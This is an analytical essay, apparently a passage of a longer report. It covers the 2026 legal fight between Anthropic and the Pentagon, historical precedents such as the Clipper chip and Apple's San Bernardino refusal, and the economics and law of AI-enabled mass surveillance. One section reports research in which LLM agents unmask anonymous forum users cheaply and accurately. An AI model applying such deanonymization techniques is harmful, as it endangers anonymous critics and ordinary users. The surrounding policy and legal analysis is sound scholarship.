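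The two rulings are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Lin saw retaliation for public criticism, while Katsas saw a reaction to a rejected contract term. Michael's memorandum supports both readings, because it contains complaints about both Anthropic's terms and its conduct in the press. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, had identified the difficulty in March. It called the company's stance principled, even noble, but argued that "the refusal itself is not speech". On that view, the Constitution protects Amodei's essays and interviews but gives him no right to keep a customer who dislikes his terms.

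The same post left open a possible exception. The Supreme Court has held that the state can't force a business to create custom expression it objects to, and a language model is arguably built out of expression. Anthropic did not make this argument in its complaint. The argument might have a better chance if the government ordered a supplier to retrain a model to do something the supplier opposed, a more direct demand than asking it to delete a line from a contract.

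An official who studied both rulings would probably conclude that Hegseth's mistake was acting so publicly. Much of Lin's evidence came from his and Trump's posts and from the breadth of what they announced. A later secretary could say nothing in public, cite the contract term and use the 2018 act. If the September decision stands, the supplier would have trouble proving retaliation and would still lose its military business. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warns in its petition that every American company that refuses a Pentagon demand faces this danger.

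Neither case concerned the June order that made Anthropic suspend two of its newest models. Constantin notes that the order also cut off developers in India overnight. The courts have ruled on how the government may use its purchasing to act against a supplier, but they have said much less about its other ways of applying pressure.

### The terms other suppliers accepted

While the cases went on, the Pentagon found suppliers willing to sign contracts. xAI accepted any lawful use and added no restrictions of its own, and Google and the other companies in the May agreements accepted "lawful operational use". OpenAI's agreement includes exceptions, which mostly rely on existing law.

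The Pentagon has said very little about what exceptions, if any, the others obtained, so the only term the whole industry can see is the one the Pentagon wanted. A company might have privately negotiated wording like OpenAI's, but a private exception does little to set a precedent, because the next supplier can't ask for an exception it has never heard of.

Trump strengthened the government's position in June. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on unless the government approved. This addresses the reasonable fear of a sudden cut-off, but it could also weaken the safeguards that suppliers run themselves, such as OpenAI's classifiers. If an update to the classifiers blocked requests that officials wanted answered, they could say it degraded the model, and it is unclear whose view would prevail.

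### How long it took to remove Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. The department missed that deadline. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the systems built on Palantir's Maven had switched "months ago". In early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude altogether, but sources told the BBC it had still been using Claude the week before.

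The removal took about seven months, during a war, and from systems in which Claude had been the only frontier model. By September, Michael was calling the change "great". Vincent reported him saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Michael had led the failed negotiations, so he had a strong reason to praise the change. One official, who spoke to Vincent anonymously, was less happy and said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do the work of four hours on government systems. But that official blamed the Pentagon's own platform, which didn't allow AI agents or access to an inbox, more than the models on it.

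The department's break with Anthropic was also less complete than these statements suggest. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, a month after the order to remove the company's products.

If the Pentagon could replace its only frontier model in seven months, a supplier gains little lasting influence over the military by refusing a use, contrary to what Hegseth claimed to fear. The replacement also weakens the argument that a refusal will prevent that use. Michael said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that the department would now keep several. The next company to object will therefore have less leverage than Anthropic did.

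### Which of these outcomes will last

Unless Congress acts, the contract term will probably outlive this administration. A new defense secretary could quickly withdraw Hegseth's January memorandum, which requires the term, and a new president could cancel the June one. But few officials of either party will want to give up discretion they already have, and companies that have already accepted "any lawful use" will find it awkward to demand restrictions later.

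The September decision, which favors the government, is a stronger precedent than Lin's ruling. Later panels of the D.C. Circuit have to follow it, and because challenges under the 2018 act go only to that court, it in practice sets the rule for the whole country. Only the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress can change it. Lin's ruling binds the agencies she named, but other judges, even in her own district, are free to disagree with it. The Ninth Circuit could also overturn it, and the Associated Press expected the government to fight it when she ruled.

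If the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and adopted Henderson's reading, the 2018 act would no longer cover a supplier that openly insists on its terms, and the Pentagon would have only its ordinary power to buy from someone else. If the court refuses to rehear the case, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to take it. Congress could settle the matter sooner by amending the 2018 act so that declining a contract term does not by itself count as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could still drop any supplier whose terms it disliked.

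Even a complete victory for Anthropic might not undo the effect on other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate among the people who know the technology best. Both groups were arguing for Anthropic's side, and nobody has measured how many firms have since kept quiet. But a company deciding whether to refuse a Pentagon demand would have to plan for months of litigation and the loss of its military customers in the meantime, even if it expected to win.

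## Whether earlier disputes over technology set lasting precedents

Dwarkesh Patel hopes that Anthropic's refusal will help set a norm against AI surveillance. Others fear that "any lawful use" will soon be too entrenched to remove. Both views rely on path dependence, the idea that early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. A country can change the gauge of its railways, for example, but the change becomes more expensive as it lays more track.

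If the Pentagon still buys AI without supplier restrictions in 2035, the 2026 dispute may have caused that, or officials may have wanted the same thing in both years. To show path dependence, we would need to find people who later wanted to act differently and found it harder because of the earlier choice.

A precedent can become hard to depart from in several ways. A court ruling binds some later judges, and lawyers can cite it to the others. Anyone who wants to change a standard contract term has to justify the change. An installed system is expensive to replace, especially after people have built other things on top of it. Public expectations make some conduct politically damaging if the public finds out about it. Five past disputes show how well each of these constraints lasts.

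### The Clipper chip and encryption

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) explains that each chip had its own key, the secret value needed to unscramble a call. The government would keep a copy of the key in two halves, one at the Commerce Department's standards institute and one at the Treasury, and police with legal authorization could get both. Officials called this key escrow. Nobody had to use the chip, but the government planned to buy so many Clipper phones that the rest of the market would follow. According to documents described in EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, the FBI privately believed that encryption of this kind would have to be mandatory.

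AT&T agreed to put the chip in its phones, but most of the industry objected. Two of the 320 public comments the standards institute received were favorable. A poll in March 1994 found that 80% of Americans opposed the chip. A few months later Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T's laboratories, showed that a user could keep the chip's encryption while disabling the part that gave police access. The administration then tried milder versions, in which private companies would hold the keys and firms that cooperated could export stronger encryption. It gave up on key escrow around the end of 1997, and in September 1999 it lifted nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption products.

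Blaze's discovery, which Kehl and colleagues call the "final death blow", may have ended the chip, but the policy survived for about three more years. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people who had been involved, including a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, and none named the flaw as the deciding factor. Most said the technology industry played the largest role by arguing that foreign customers would not buy products that Washington could unlock. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's committee on encryption, recalled that the policy papers sent to the president never mentioned the lawsuits over encryption rules.

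The interviewees were remembering events from more than 20 years earlier, and some had reputations to protect. One former National Security Agency official disagreed with the rest and thought the court rulings had been the main cause. But the timing fits the commercial explanation. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it outright that October. After that, American companies had little hope of selling escrowed products abroad.

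Privacy campaigners' victory in the 1990s dispute over encryption has lasted almost 30 years, partly because banks, shops and hospitals moved online and came to rely on strong encryption. Weakening it would now hurt many organizations that took no part in the dispute. Jim Dempsey, a former campaigner for encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that inertia favored the government in the 1990s, when limits on encryption would stay unless someone removed them, and that it now favors industry. A 1994 law also helped. Congress required phone carriers to make their networks accessible to wiretaps, but exempted them from decrypting customers' messages unless they had supplied the encryption and held the key.

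It is less clear that the dispute itself decided the outcome. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) credits both new technology and public opinion with defeating most of the government's encryption rules. Mitch Kapor, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks encryption would have spread whatever officials did. If he is right, the campaign against Clipper may only have brought the result forward by a few years.

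The government also kept trying to read encrypted messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a National Security Agency effort, begun around 2000, to break or weaken commercial encryption, partly by influencing international standards. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency invested in secret methods because it had lost the public argument. The precedent was valuable because it kept the government from openly requiring companies to build in access, but their products were still vulnerable to government surveillance.

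### The collection of Americans' phone records

After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency asked large phone companies for records of who called whom, when and for how long. Most complied, but Qwest, a carrier in the western states, refused because it doubted the request was legal. Its refusal stayed secret until newspapers reported on the program in 2006, so other companies could not follow its example, and the agency kept collecting records from the rest.

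The companies' informal help gradually gained legal protection. In 2006 the secret surveillance court began approving the collection under the broad reading of "relevant" that Patel criticizes. When customers sued the companies over their help with the wider surveillance effort, Congress shielded them with a 2008 law. Path dependence favored the government here, because a court had approved the program and a statute protected the cooperating companies by the time the public had a clear picture of it.

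This began to reverse after Snowden leaked an order to Verizon, another carrier, in June 2013. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the Patriot Act had never authorized the program. Less than four weeks later, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with phone companies and required the NSA to request those connected to a specific person, account or device. The NSA abandoned even this smaller program in 2019, after technical problems had led it to receive records it was not entitled to have.

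Patel cites this history as a warning about loose laws, but it also shows, more encouragingly than his account implies, that Congress can end an entrenched practice. The practice had lasted about 14 years, and the ban has lasted 11 so far. The reform was unusually easy, though, because the board had found that the program achieved little. An AI system that officials believed was catching terrorists every month would be much harder to give up. The ban was also narrow, since it restricted what the agency could demand from phone companies but did not stop it from buying other data from brokers.

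### Apple's refusal to unlock an iPhone

In December 2015 a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. The FBI seized an iPhone that one of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used for work. Its software could erase the data after ten wrong passcode guesses, so investigators could not simply try every combination. On 16 February 2016 a court ordered Apple to help, which would have required the company to write a special version of its operating system that allowed unlimited guesses. Apple refused and asked the court to withdraw the order.

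The judge never ruled on the request. On 21 March prosecutors told the court that an outside company had shown the FBI a way into the phone, and a week later they dropped the case. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018) that the phone held only information about work and nothing about the plot.

Some officials had wanted a court ruling more than they wanted the phone's data. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that a senior FBI official called the phone the "poster child" for the bureau's problem with encryption. The head of one FBI unit knew that a contractor had finished almost 90% of a method for unlocking such phones, but he asked the contractor to prioritize it only around the time prosecutors went to court. When the method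 worked, the head of the unit responsible for Farook's phone was frustrated that the case against Apple could not continue, and he asked the other unit head why he had brought in the contractor. The inspector general found that officials had told Congress and the court the truth as they knew it. Just Security's *A Damning Exoneration* concludes more harshly that they did not know of another way into the phone because they did not care to know.

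Neither the government nor Apple got the precedent it wanted, and by 2018 the Justice Department was again asking for access to encrypted devices. Apple's engineering remained an obstacle, because the contractor had found a way into only one model running one version of the software, and investigators would have to find new ways into later ones. Apple later introduced Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys to a customer's online backups on the customer's own devices, where Apple can't reach them.

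A government can still force a company to choose between offering such a feature and staying in a market. In February 2025 Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain after receiving a secret order to keep customers' data accessible. American officials objected, and Trump compared the demand to something one hears about with China. The US Justice Department had itself sought a way past Apple's security nine years earlier. Britain later narrowed the order to users in the UK, and Apple challenged that version too (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). A tribunal confirmed on 19 November 2026 that an order existed and will consider in 2027 whether it is lawful, so the question Apple raised over San Bernardino ten years earlier is open again in Britain. A government spokesperson said that such decisions must not be made "in the boardrooms of technology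 companies" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*), almost the same argument that Palmer Luckey used against Anthropic.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, the drone-footage program. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It also published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

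Other companies took over the work. That October, Microsoft said it would sell the Pentagon whatever AI it needed. In February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance, which had lasted less than seven years, and argued that democracies should lead AI development. That December the Pentagon launched its internal AI platform with Google's Gemini as the first model, and five months later Google signed the agreement for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Maven kept growing, and court filings from June 2026 showed that the military had also used xAI's Grok in it during the war with Iran.

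The protest changed what Google's employees had to work on for several years, which may have mattered a great deal to them. But it is hard to find any lasting effect on the Pentagon. Although the refusal was public, principled and popular with Google's staff, it did not make it harder for the Pentagon to sign the next contract.

### The norm against using nuclear weapons

Patel's own example of a successful norm is the one against using nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since August 1945. But the norm did not begin with an early refusal. The United States used two atomic bombs within a month of its first test, and for years afterward many officials expected to use more. President Eisenhower said publicly in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

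The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that moral revulsion gradually changed what leaders thought they could do with nuclear weapons. Protest movements, non-nuclear countries and debates at the United Nations all made these weapons seem different from others. Her best evidence comes from wars in which the enemy had no nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Vietnam even when it was losing, and she finds that U.S. officials during that war and the 1991 Gulf War treated their use as close to unthinkable.

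Her critics give more weight to self-interest. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but its Soviet ally did, and commanders often had few targets better suited to nuclear bombs than to conventional ones. T. V. Paul, another political scientist, describes a "tradition" of non-use that rests partly on leaders' concern for their reputation and their fear of setting a precedent for others. In 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would save 20,000 US soldiers. Around 60% approved of the strike, even when told it would kill two million civilians.

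The survey seriously undermines the idea that ordinary citizens hold the taboo firmly. It undermines Tannenwald's claim about officials less, because they have to consider allies, history and retaliation in a way that survey respondents do not. No leader could use a nuclear weapon in secret, and both sides agree that one who used it would face consequences, though they disagree about whether these would be mostly moral or mostly strategic.

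### What the lasting precedents had in common

The precedents that lasted affected people who had no part in the original dispute. A bank that opened in 2010 needs strong encryption as much as the companies that fought the Clipper chip did. The USA Freedom Act binds directors of the National Security Agency who took office long after Snowden's leak. By contrast, Google's pledge bound only Google, and Apple's refusal left every other company free to help the FBI.

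Companies' financial incentives also affected whether a precedent lasted. Companies that sold encryption made more money if they defended it, so they lobbied for years. Google gave up revenue for as long as it stayed out of weapons work, and once its competitors had the contracts, it could not easily see what the sacrifice was achieving. I expect few companies would keep such a promise indefinitely.

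Public support had less effect on its own. Most Americans opposed Clipper in 1994, but the administration pursued key escrow for another three years. Stewart Baker, the National Security Agency's top lawyer in the early 1990s, told Jarvis and Martin that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins", and that privacy groups are much less formidable without industry. Public anger over phone records had a lasting effect because Congress passed a statute in response. Court rulings mattered less than their prominence might suggest, at least in these cases. The White House apparently paid little attention to the encryption lawsuits, the Apple case produced no ruling, and the 2015 appeals decision mattered mostly because it put pressure on Congress.

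In both cases another supplier weakened the effect of the refusal, but more so for Google than for Apple. The Pentagon could replace Google completely. The FBI's contractor could get into the phone only by defeating protections Apple had already built, and it would have to start again when those protections changed. A refusal is therefore harder to get around when it takes the form of a technical obstacle than when a company only declines to do the work.

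### How far the comparison carries to frontier models

Anthropic's refusal looks most like Google's, because it rested on a contract term rather than a technical obstacle and competitors soon took over the work. Judging by the earlier disputes, the refusal alone will probably have little lasting effect on the Pentagon. It could still matter if it leads to a statute, as Snowden's leak did. Congress is now considering limits, partly in response to the dispute.

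Supporters of Anthropic might prefer the comparison with encryption, which their side won. As encryption became cheap and freely available, governments found it harder to read people's messages, and campaigners could tell officials that its spread could not be reversed. The spread of cheap, capable AI models instead makes it easier for governments to watch people, so the argument from inevitability now helps officials.

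The "any lawful use" term also has better prospects than Clipper did. Clipper could succeed only if millions of ordinary customers, many of them abroad, bought the phones, while the Pentagon needs only one or two good suppliers to accept its contract term. But companies may accept government terms without much commitment. In 1996, 11 companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop a version of key escrow in return for permission to export stronger encryption. The alliance eventually had more than 50 members. Within about a year, the chief executive of one founding member, RSA, was attacking the government's policy in The New York Times, and the policy ended soon afterward. The AI companies that signed this year might turn against the term just as quickly if they began to lose customers over it.

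Maven's history suggests that a platform is more likely to become entrenched than the models inside it. The program has run since 2017, while its companies and models have changed several times. Officers learn the platform, connect their data to it and organize their work around it, which makes it much harder to replace than any single model. A rule that the platform must log every order, or require a second person's approval, might therefore outlast any restriction that comes with Claude or Grok. If the platform is built without such rules, their absence might also last.

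The nuclear comparison applies least well to AI. Leaders know that the whole world would see a nuclear explosion, but a government can analyse its residents' data for years without anyone outside noticing. Nuclear restraint also had a decade or more to develop while the weapons changed relatively slowly. If AI improves as fast as Patel and many others expect, governments may depend on it heavily before any similar norm has formed. We can't tell from the five cases whether that would make the first rules unusually important, because there would be less time to correct them, or obsolete within a few years.

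### What would count as evidence against the claim

These five disputes are a biased sample, because people remember them for the important consequences that seemed to follow. Nobody has counted the arguments between governments and technology companies that had no lasting effect. Even among these five, one refusal faded within seven years and another ended without settling anything. The famous successes therefore make the claim that early disputes usually shape later norms look stronger than it is.

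Later events could weaken the claim further. If a new administration wrote supplier restrictions back into its contracts and met no resistance from officials or companies, that would suggest that "any lawful use" was never hard to reverse. If allied governments that had no public fight with a supplier ended up with the same terms as the Pentagon, a shared military interest would explain the result better than the dispute does. Patel's more specific claim about expectations would be in doubt if an agency's AI surveillance of Americans became public and drew no more opposition than similar programs did before 2026.

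The best evidence that the 2026 dispute set a precedent would come from records of later negotiations. If officials say they would like to accept a limit but cannot because no existing contract has one, or if a company wins a limit by pointing to Anthropic's, then the dispute will have made a later choice harder or easier.

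## Whether AI makes mass surveillance cheap, and whether the law forbids it

In defending Anthropic, Dwarkesh Patel assumes that AI is making surveillance cheap and that American law does little to stop it. He is mostly right about the cost, at least once an agency has the data. He described the law too broadly when he published his essay in March 2026, and the Supreme Court has since extended constitutional protection to more of the data he worried about. The Court has not yet ruled on data the government buys.

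### Why agencies could not watch everyone

Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff. In a post on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak writes that 1% of East Germans were informants for the Stasi, the secret police, on top of its full-time employees. The same share of Americans would be about 3.4 million people, more than the federal government's civilian workforce.

Computers later made it easy to collect information without informants, but someone still had to look at it. If one guard can watch 20 screens, monitoring 100 million cameras around the clock would take five million guards at any moment, or about 21 million to cover every shift. At $50,000 each, they would cost roughly $1 trillion a year. No government would pay that, so most camera footage goes unwatched unless someone reports a crime.

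### What it would cost to watch every camera

Patel replaces the guards with an open model that can interpret images. Models take in text and images as tokens, small units that suppliers charge for. He assumes that the United States has 100 million cameras and that the model processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens per frame and $0.10 per million tokens.

At one frame every ten seconds, a camera produces about 3.15 million frames a year. At 1,000 tokens a frame, that is 3.15 billion tokens, which cost $315 at $0.10 per million tokens. Processing the footage from 100 million cameras would therefore cost $31.5 billion a year. The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on intelligence, so it could pay for this only by giving up a lot of other things.

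The price is falling quickly, though. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

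Other estimates are lower. Patel assumed a tenfold yearly fall, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold yearly fall. The table applies three of these rates to Patel's $31.5 billion.

| Assumed yearly fall in price | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | $2.4 billion | $190 million |
| 10-fold (Patel) | $3.2 billion | $320 million |
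| 5-fold (low end of *The Price of Progress*) | $6.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

The slowest rate may be the most realistic for cameras. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest, by about 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a given level, and that two years later they fall 4.7-fold a year. Models have been able to describe pictures for several years, so the fastest price drops are probably over. Also, none of the five tests involved watching video. But even if prices fall only 4.7-fold a year, the analysis would cost about $1.4 billion after two years, which a large intelligence agency could afford.

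### What the estimate leaves out

Patel gives no source for his figure of 100 million cameras. Sampling one frame every ten seconds would also miss a lot, because a person walks about 14 meters in that time and could cross a camera's view between frames. Sampling one frame a second would raise the initial cost to $315 billion, but if prices fell 13-fold a year, the higher cost would delay the program by only about 11 months.

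Getting the footage is a bigger problem, and cheaper models don't help with that. Many cameras belong to homeowners, shops and offices. Some store their recordings only on site and erase them after a few days. To get footage from all of these cameras, the government would need the owners' consent, many legal orders, or a deal with the companies that store the video.

An agency would also have to transmit and store the pictures. Suppose each frame takes 100 kilobytes and storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month. Keeping the most recent month of frames from every camera would then cost about $620 million a year, excluding transmission. That is far less than Patel's $31.5 billion, but more than three times what the analysis would cost after falling 13-fold a year for two years. The agency could avoid most of the storage cost by keeping only the model's written notes, but it would then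 have no pictures to check them against.

So the estimate shows that the cost of analysis will soon be too low to prevent a national camera program, though the program as a whole could still be expensive. A government could avoid most of these difficulties by using only the cameras it already controls, or by starting with searchable data that companies have already collected.

### Identifying anonymous writers

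Online posts are one example of such data. Many people write under false names and rely on the fact that hardly anyone would spend hours working out who they are. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models can do this work. (One of the six authors works at Anthropic.)

Researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They had a model summarize each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%. When it offered a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

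In a larger test, a system built from several models had to find the Hacker News accounts of 987 people among about 89,000 candidates. It found 45% of them, even though the researchers had it answer only when its confidence was high enough that 99% of its answers were correct. An older statistical method, which they adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1% at the same 99% accuracy.

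The researchers acknowledge that these people were easier to identify than most, because someone who links to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying very hard to stay anonymous. People who had written more were also easier to identify. When the researchers split each Reddit user's comments on films into two profiles, the system could match only 3% of users who had mentioned a single film in both, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. They also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. It identified nine of the 33 scientists they tried, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

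An agency would often have to search among far more than 89,000 people. Lermen and colleagues project that with 100 million candidates the system would still find about 27% of its targets, with 90% of its answers correct. That projection extends the trend a long way, so it could easily be wrong. But at $4 an attempt, an agency could try a million accounts for $4 million, so even a much lower success rate would put people who criticize a government anonymously at greater risk.

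The models mostly use the same clues that a skilled investigator would, such as a former employer or a hometown, but they cost less. People who relied on being too unimportant to investigate have therefore lost more protection than people who were already worth an investigator's time.

### Why an accurate system can still flag mostly innocent people

Errors limit what a government can do with cheap analysis, but how much they limit it depends on what the government is looking for. Suppose 100 people in a city of one million are planning a violent attack, and a system flags 99% of them and only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged would be plotters.

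The police would need to investigate about 10,000 people to find the 99, so they would again have too few staff. They could use a second AI system to check the list cheaply, but this would help only if the two systems made different mistakes. If both treat an interest in chemistry as a sign of bomb-making, the second will approve many of the first one's errors. Identification has the same weakness. Lermen and colleagues note that most guesses will be wrong when few of the people being sought are in the database.

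The problem mostly disappears when the government is looking for something common. Suppose 50,000 people in the same city went to a protest, and a system with the same error rates tries to list them. It flags 49,500 protesters and 9,500 other people, so about 84% of its list is correct. A government that only wants to frighten its opponents may not care that the other 16% weren't at the protest. Cheap surveillance is therefore much better suited to finding members of a large opposition movement than terrorists.

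Critics often argue that mass surveillance doesn't work because it produces too many false alarms. That is a good argument against using it to prevent rare crimes, but it gives little reassurance to people with popular political views.

### What the Fourth Amendment covers

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and requires warrants to rest on probable cause and specify what officers will search. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for some records they share with a business, including bank records and the phone numbers they dial. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

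Patel's claim that Americans have "no Fourth Amendment protection" over data they share with a third party was already too broad in March. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they get days or months of a suspect's phone location records from a carrier, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. Police generally need a warrant for such a search. A federal appeals court also held in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment protects the contents of emails a provider stores.

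In June 2026 the Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a six-to-three majority that police conducted a search when they obtained Okello Chatrie's location data from Google, as the Defender Services Office's *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports. Police had been investigating the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). They used a "geofence" warrant, which asks a company for information about the phones near a place at a given time, and Google's records led them to Chatrie.

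ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) calls the decision a significant extension of *Carpenter* because the police had asked for only two hours of data, and because it covers the more precise locations that newer devices record. An agency that demanded everyone's location history from Google would now clearly be conducting a search, even if it asked for only a few hours at a time.

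Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* notes that the Court left lower courts to consider whether the police's warrant had probable cause and was specific enough. This matters for mass surveillance because a geofence warrant covers everyone who was nearby, most of whom are not suspects. If courts approve such warrants easily, police will still be able to search the records of large groups by applying for a warrant.

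Neither decision abolished the third-party doctrine. The Fourth Amendment still doesn't protect bank records or dialed numbers, although some statutes limit how officials can get them. In *Carpenter*, the Court also said it was not questioning ordinary security cameras or considering collection for national security. Much of what people fear from the Pentagon's use of AI falls into those two categories.

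A court might still decide that using AI to analyze footage from many ordinary cameras is legally different from using the cameras alone. In 2021 the appeals court that will now reconsider Chatrie's case ruled against Baltimore's police, who had used aircraft to photograph most of the city by day. Any single photograph revealed little, but by combining them the police could follow people's movements for days. A model that tracked people across thousands of street cameras would do much the same. The Supreme Court has not said whether it agrees with the appeals court's reasoning.

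### Data that the government buys

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the government demanded records from companies. Agencies can often buy similar records from data brokers, companies that gather personal information from apps, websites and other businesses and sell it. Barak says governments sometimes "launder" surveillance this way. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* reported in March that federal law placed few limits on what the government could do with data bought from brokers.

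The wording of *Chatrie* supports arguments both for and against letting agencies buy location records from brokers. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes the Court as saying that a person has "a reasonable expectation of privacy in records about his cell phone's location." If the privacy interest belongs to the person, it is hard to see why that interest should disappear when a broker offers the records for sale. But in the same passage the Court says that police intruded on that interest when they "demand[ed] the information", and an agency that buys data can argue that it demanded nothing. Government lawyers can also argue that anyone with enough money could have bought the same records.

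I expect the first argument to become more persuasive for location data, because allowing purchases would let police buy what they may not simply demand under *Chatrie*. The argument would be weaker for web browsing or shopping records, which the Court has not protected in the same way. A model can combine those records with public information to infer much of what location data would reveal, including where someone lives and worships.

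Congress could settle the question by statute. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, told Axios that the department already had enough policy to avoid a regulatory vacuum. He may be right that the policies exist, but the department can rewrite them itself. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told Axios that AI had made the old problem of agencies exceeding their legal powers much worse, and that the country needed new rules.

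Even clear rules are hard to enforce against secret analysis. Courts usually hear Fourth Amendment claims when a defendant asks a judge to exclude evidence from a criminal case, as Chatrie did. Someone on an intelligence agency's list may never face charges or learn that the list exists, so she has no good chance to challenge it. This is partly why the telephone-records program lasted for years.

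Whether the law forbids mass surveillance depends on the data and how the government gets it. In most criminal investigations, an agency now breaks the law if it demands location records without a warrant. It is probably legal, though, for an agency to buy browsing records and have a model analyse them. The Pentagon's assurance that mass surveillance is already illegal is much closer to the truth for the demanded location records than for the purchased browsing records.

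### Whether surveillance reduces dissent

The best evidence that AI surveillance can suppress dissent comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of almost three million government contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They looked at facial-recognition purchases by police and other security agencies in each prefecture, an administrative area below the province.

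Unrest led officials to buy more AI. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, AI purchases in the next three months rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduced unrest, because officials bought it where they already expected trouble. The researchers therefore used weather conditions that make protests more likely and that local officials do not control. They checked whether these conditions led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more AI.

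A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of security AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. These results fit Patel's claim about staff well, since cameras seem to have helped control protest only when software could interpret what they recorded.

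The round numbers make the result look more certain than it is. In two of the four versions of the main calculation, the effect of AI passed only a loose test of statistical significance, which chance alone would pass about one time in ten. News reports may also miss some protests, although the researchers found similar results for more and less politically sensitive kinds of unrest. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The study also covers facial recognition that predates today's language models, in a country where courts offer protesters little protection.

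Beraja and colleagues counted unrest, which isn't quite the same as dissent. People may stop expressing an opinion long before anyone arrests them for it. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models this mathematically. In the model, people choose how openly to dissent based on how much they want to, how bold they are and how likely they think punishment is, while the authorities adjust their policy in response. This helps explain how surveillance could quiet people without many arrests, but the model provides no evidence of how often that happens.

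Recent research on surveillance in democracies shows more about how the systems work than about whether they silence anyone. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It traces each one from first proposal through design, testing and use, based on public documents, news investigations and earlier research. The American case is Flock Safety's license-plate readers, and the British one is police vans with live facial recognition.

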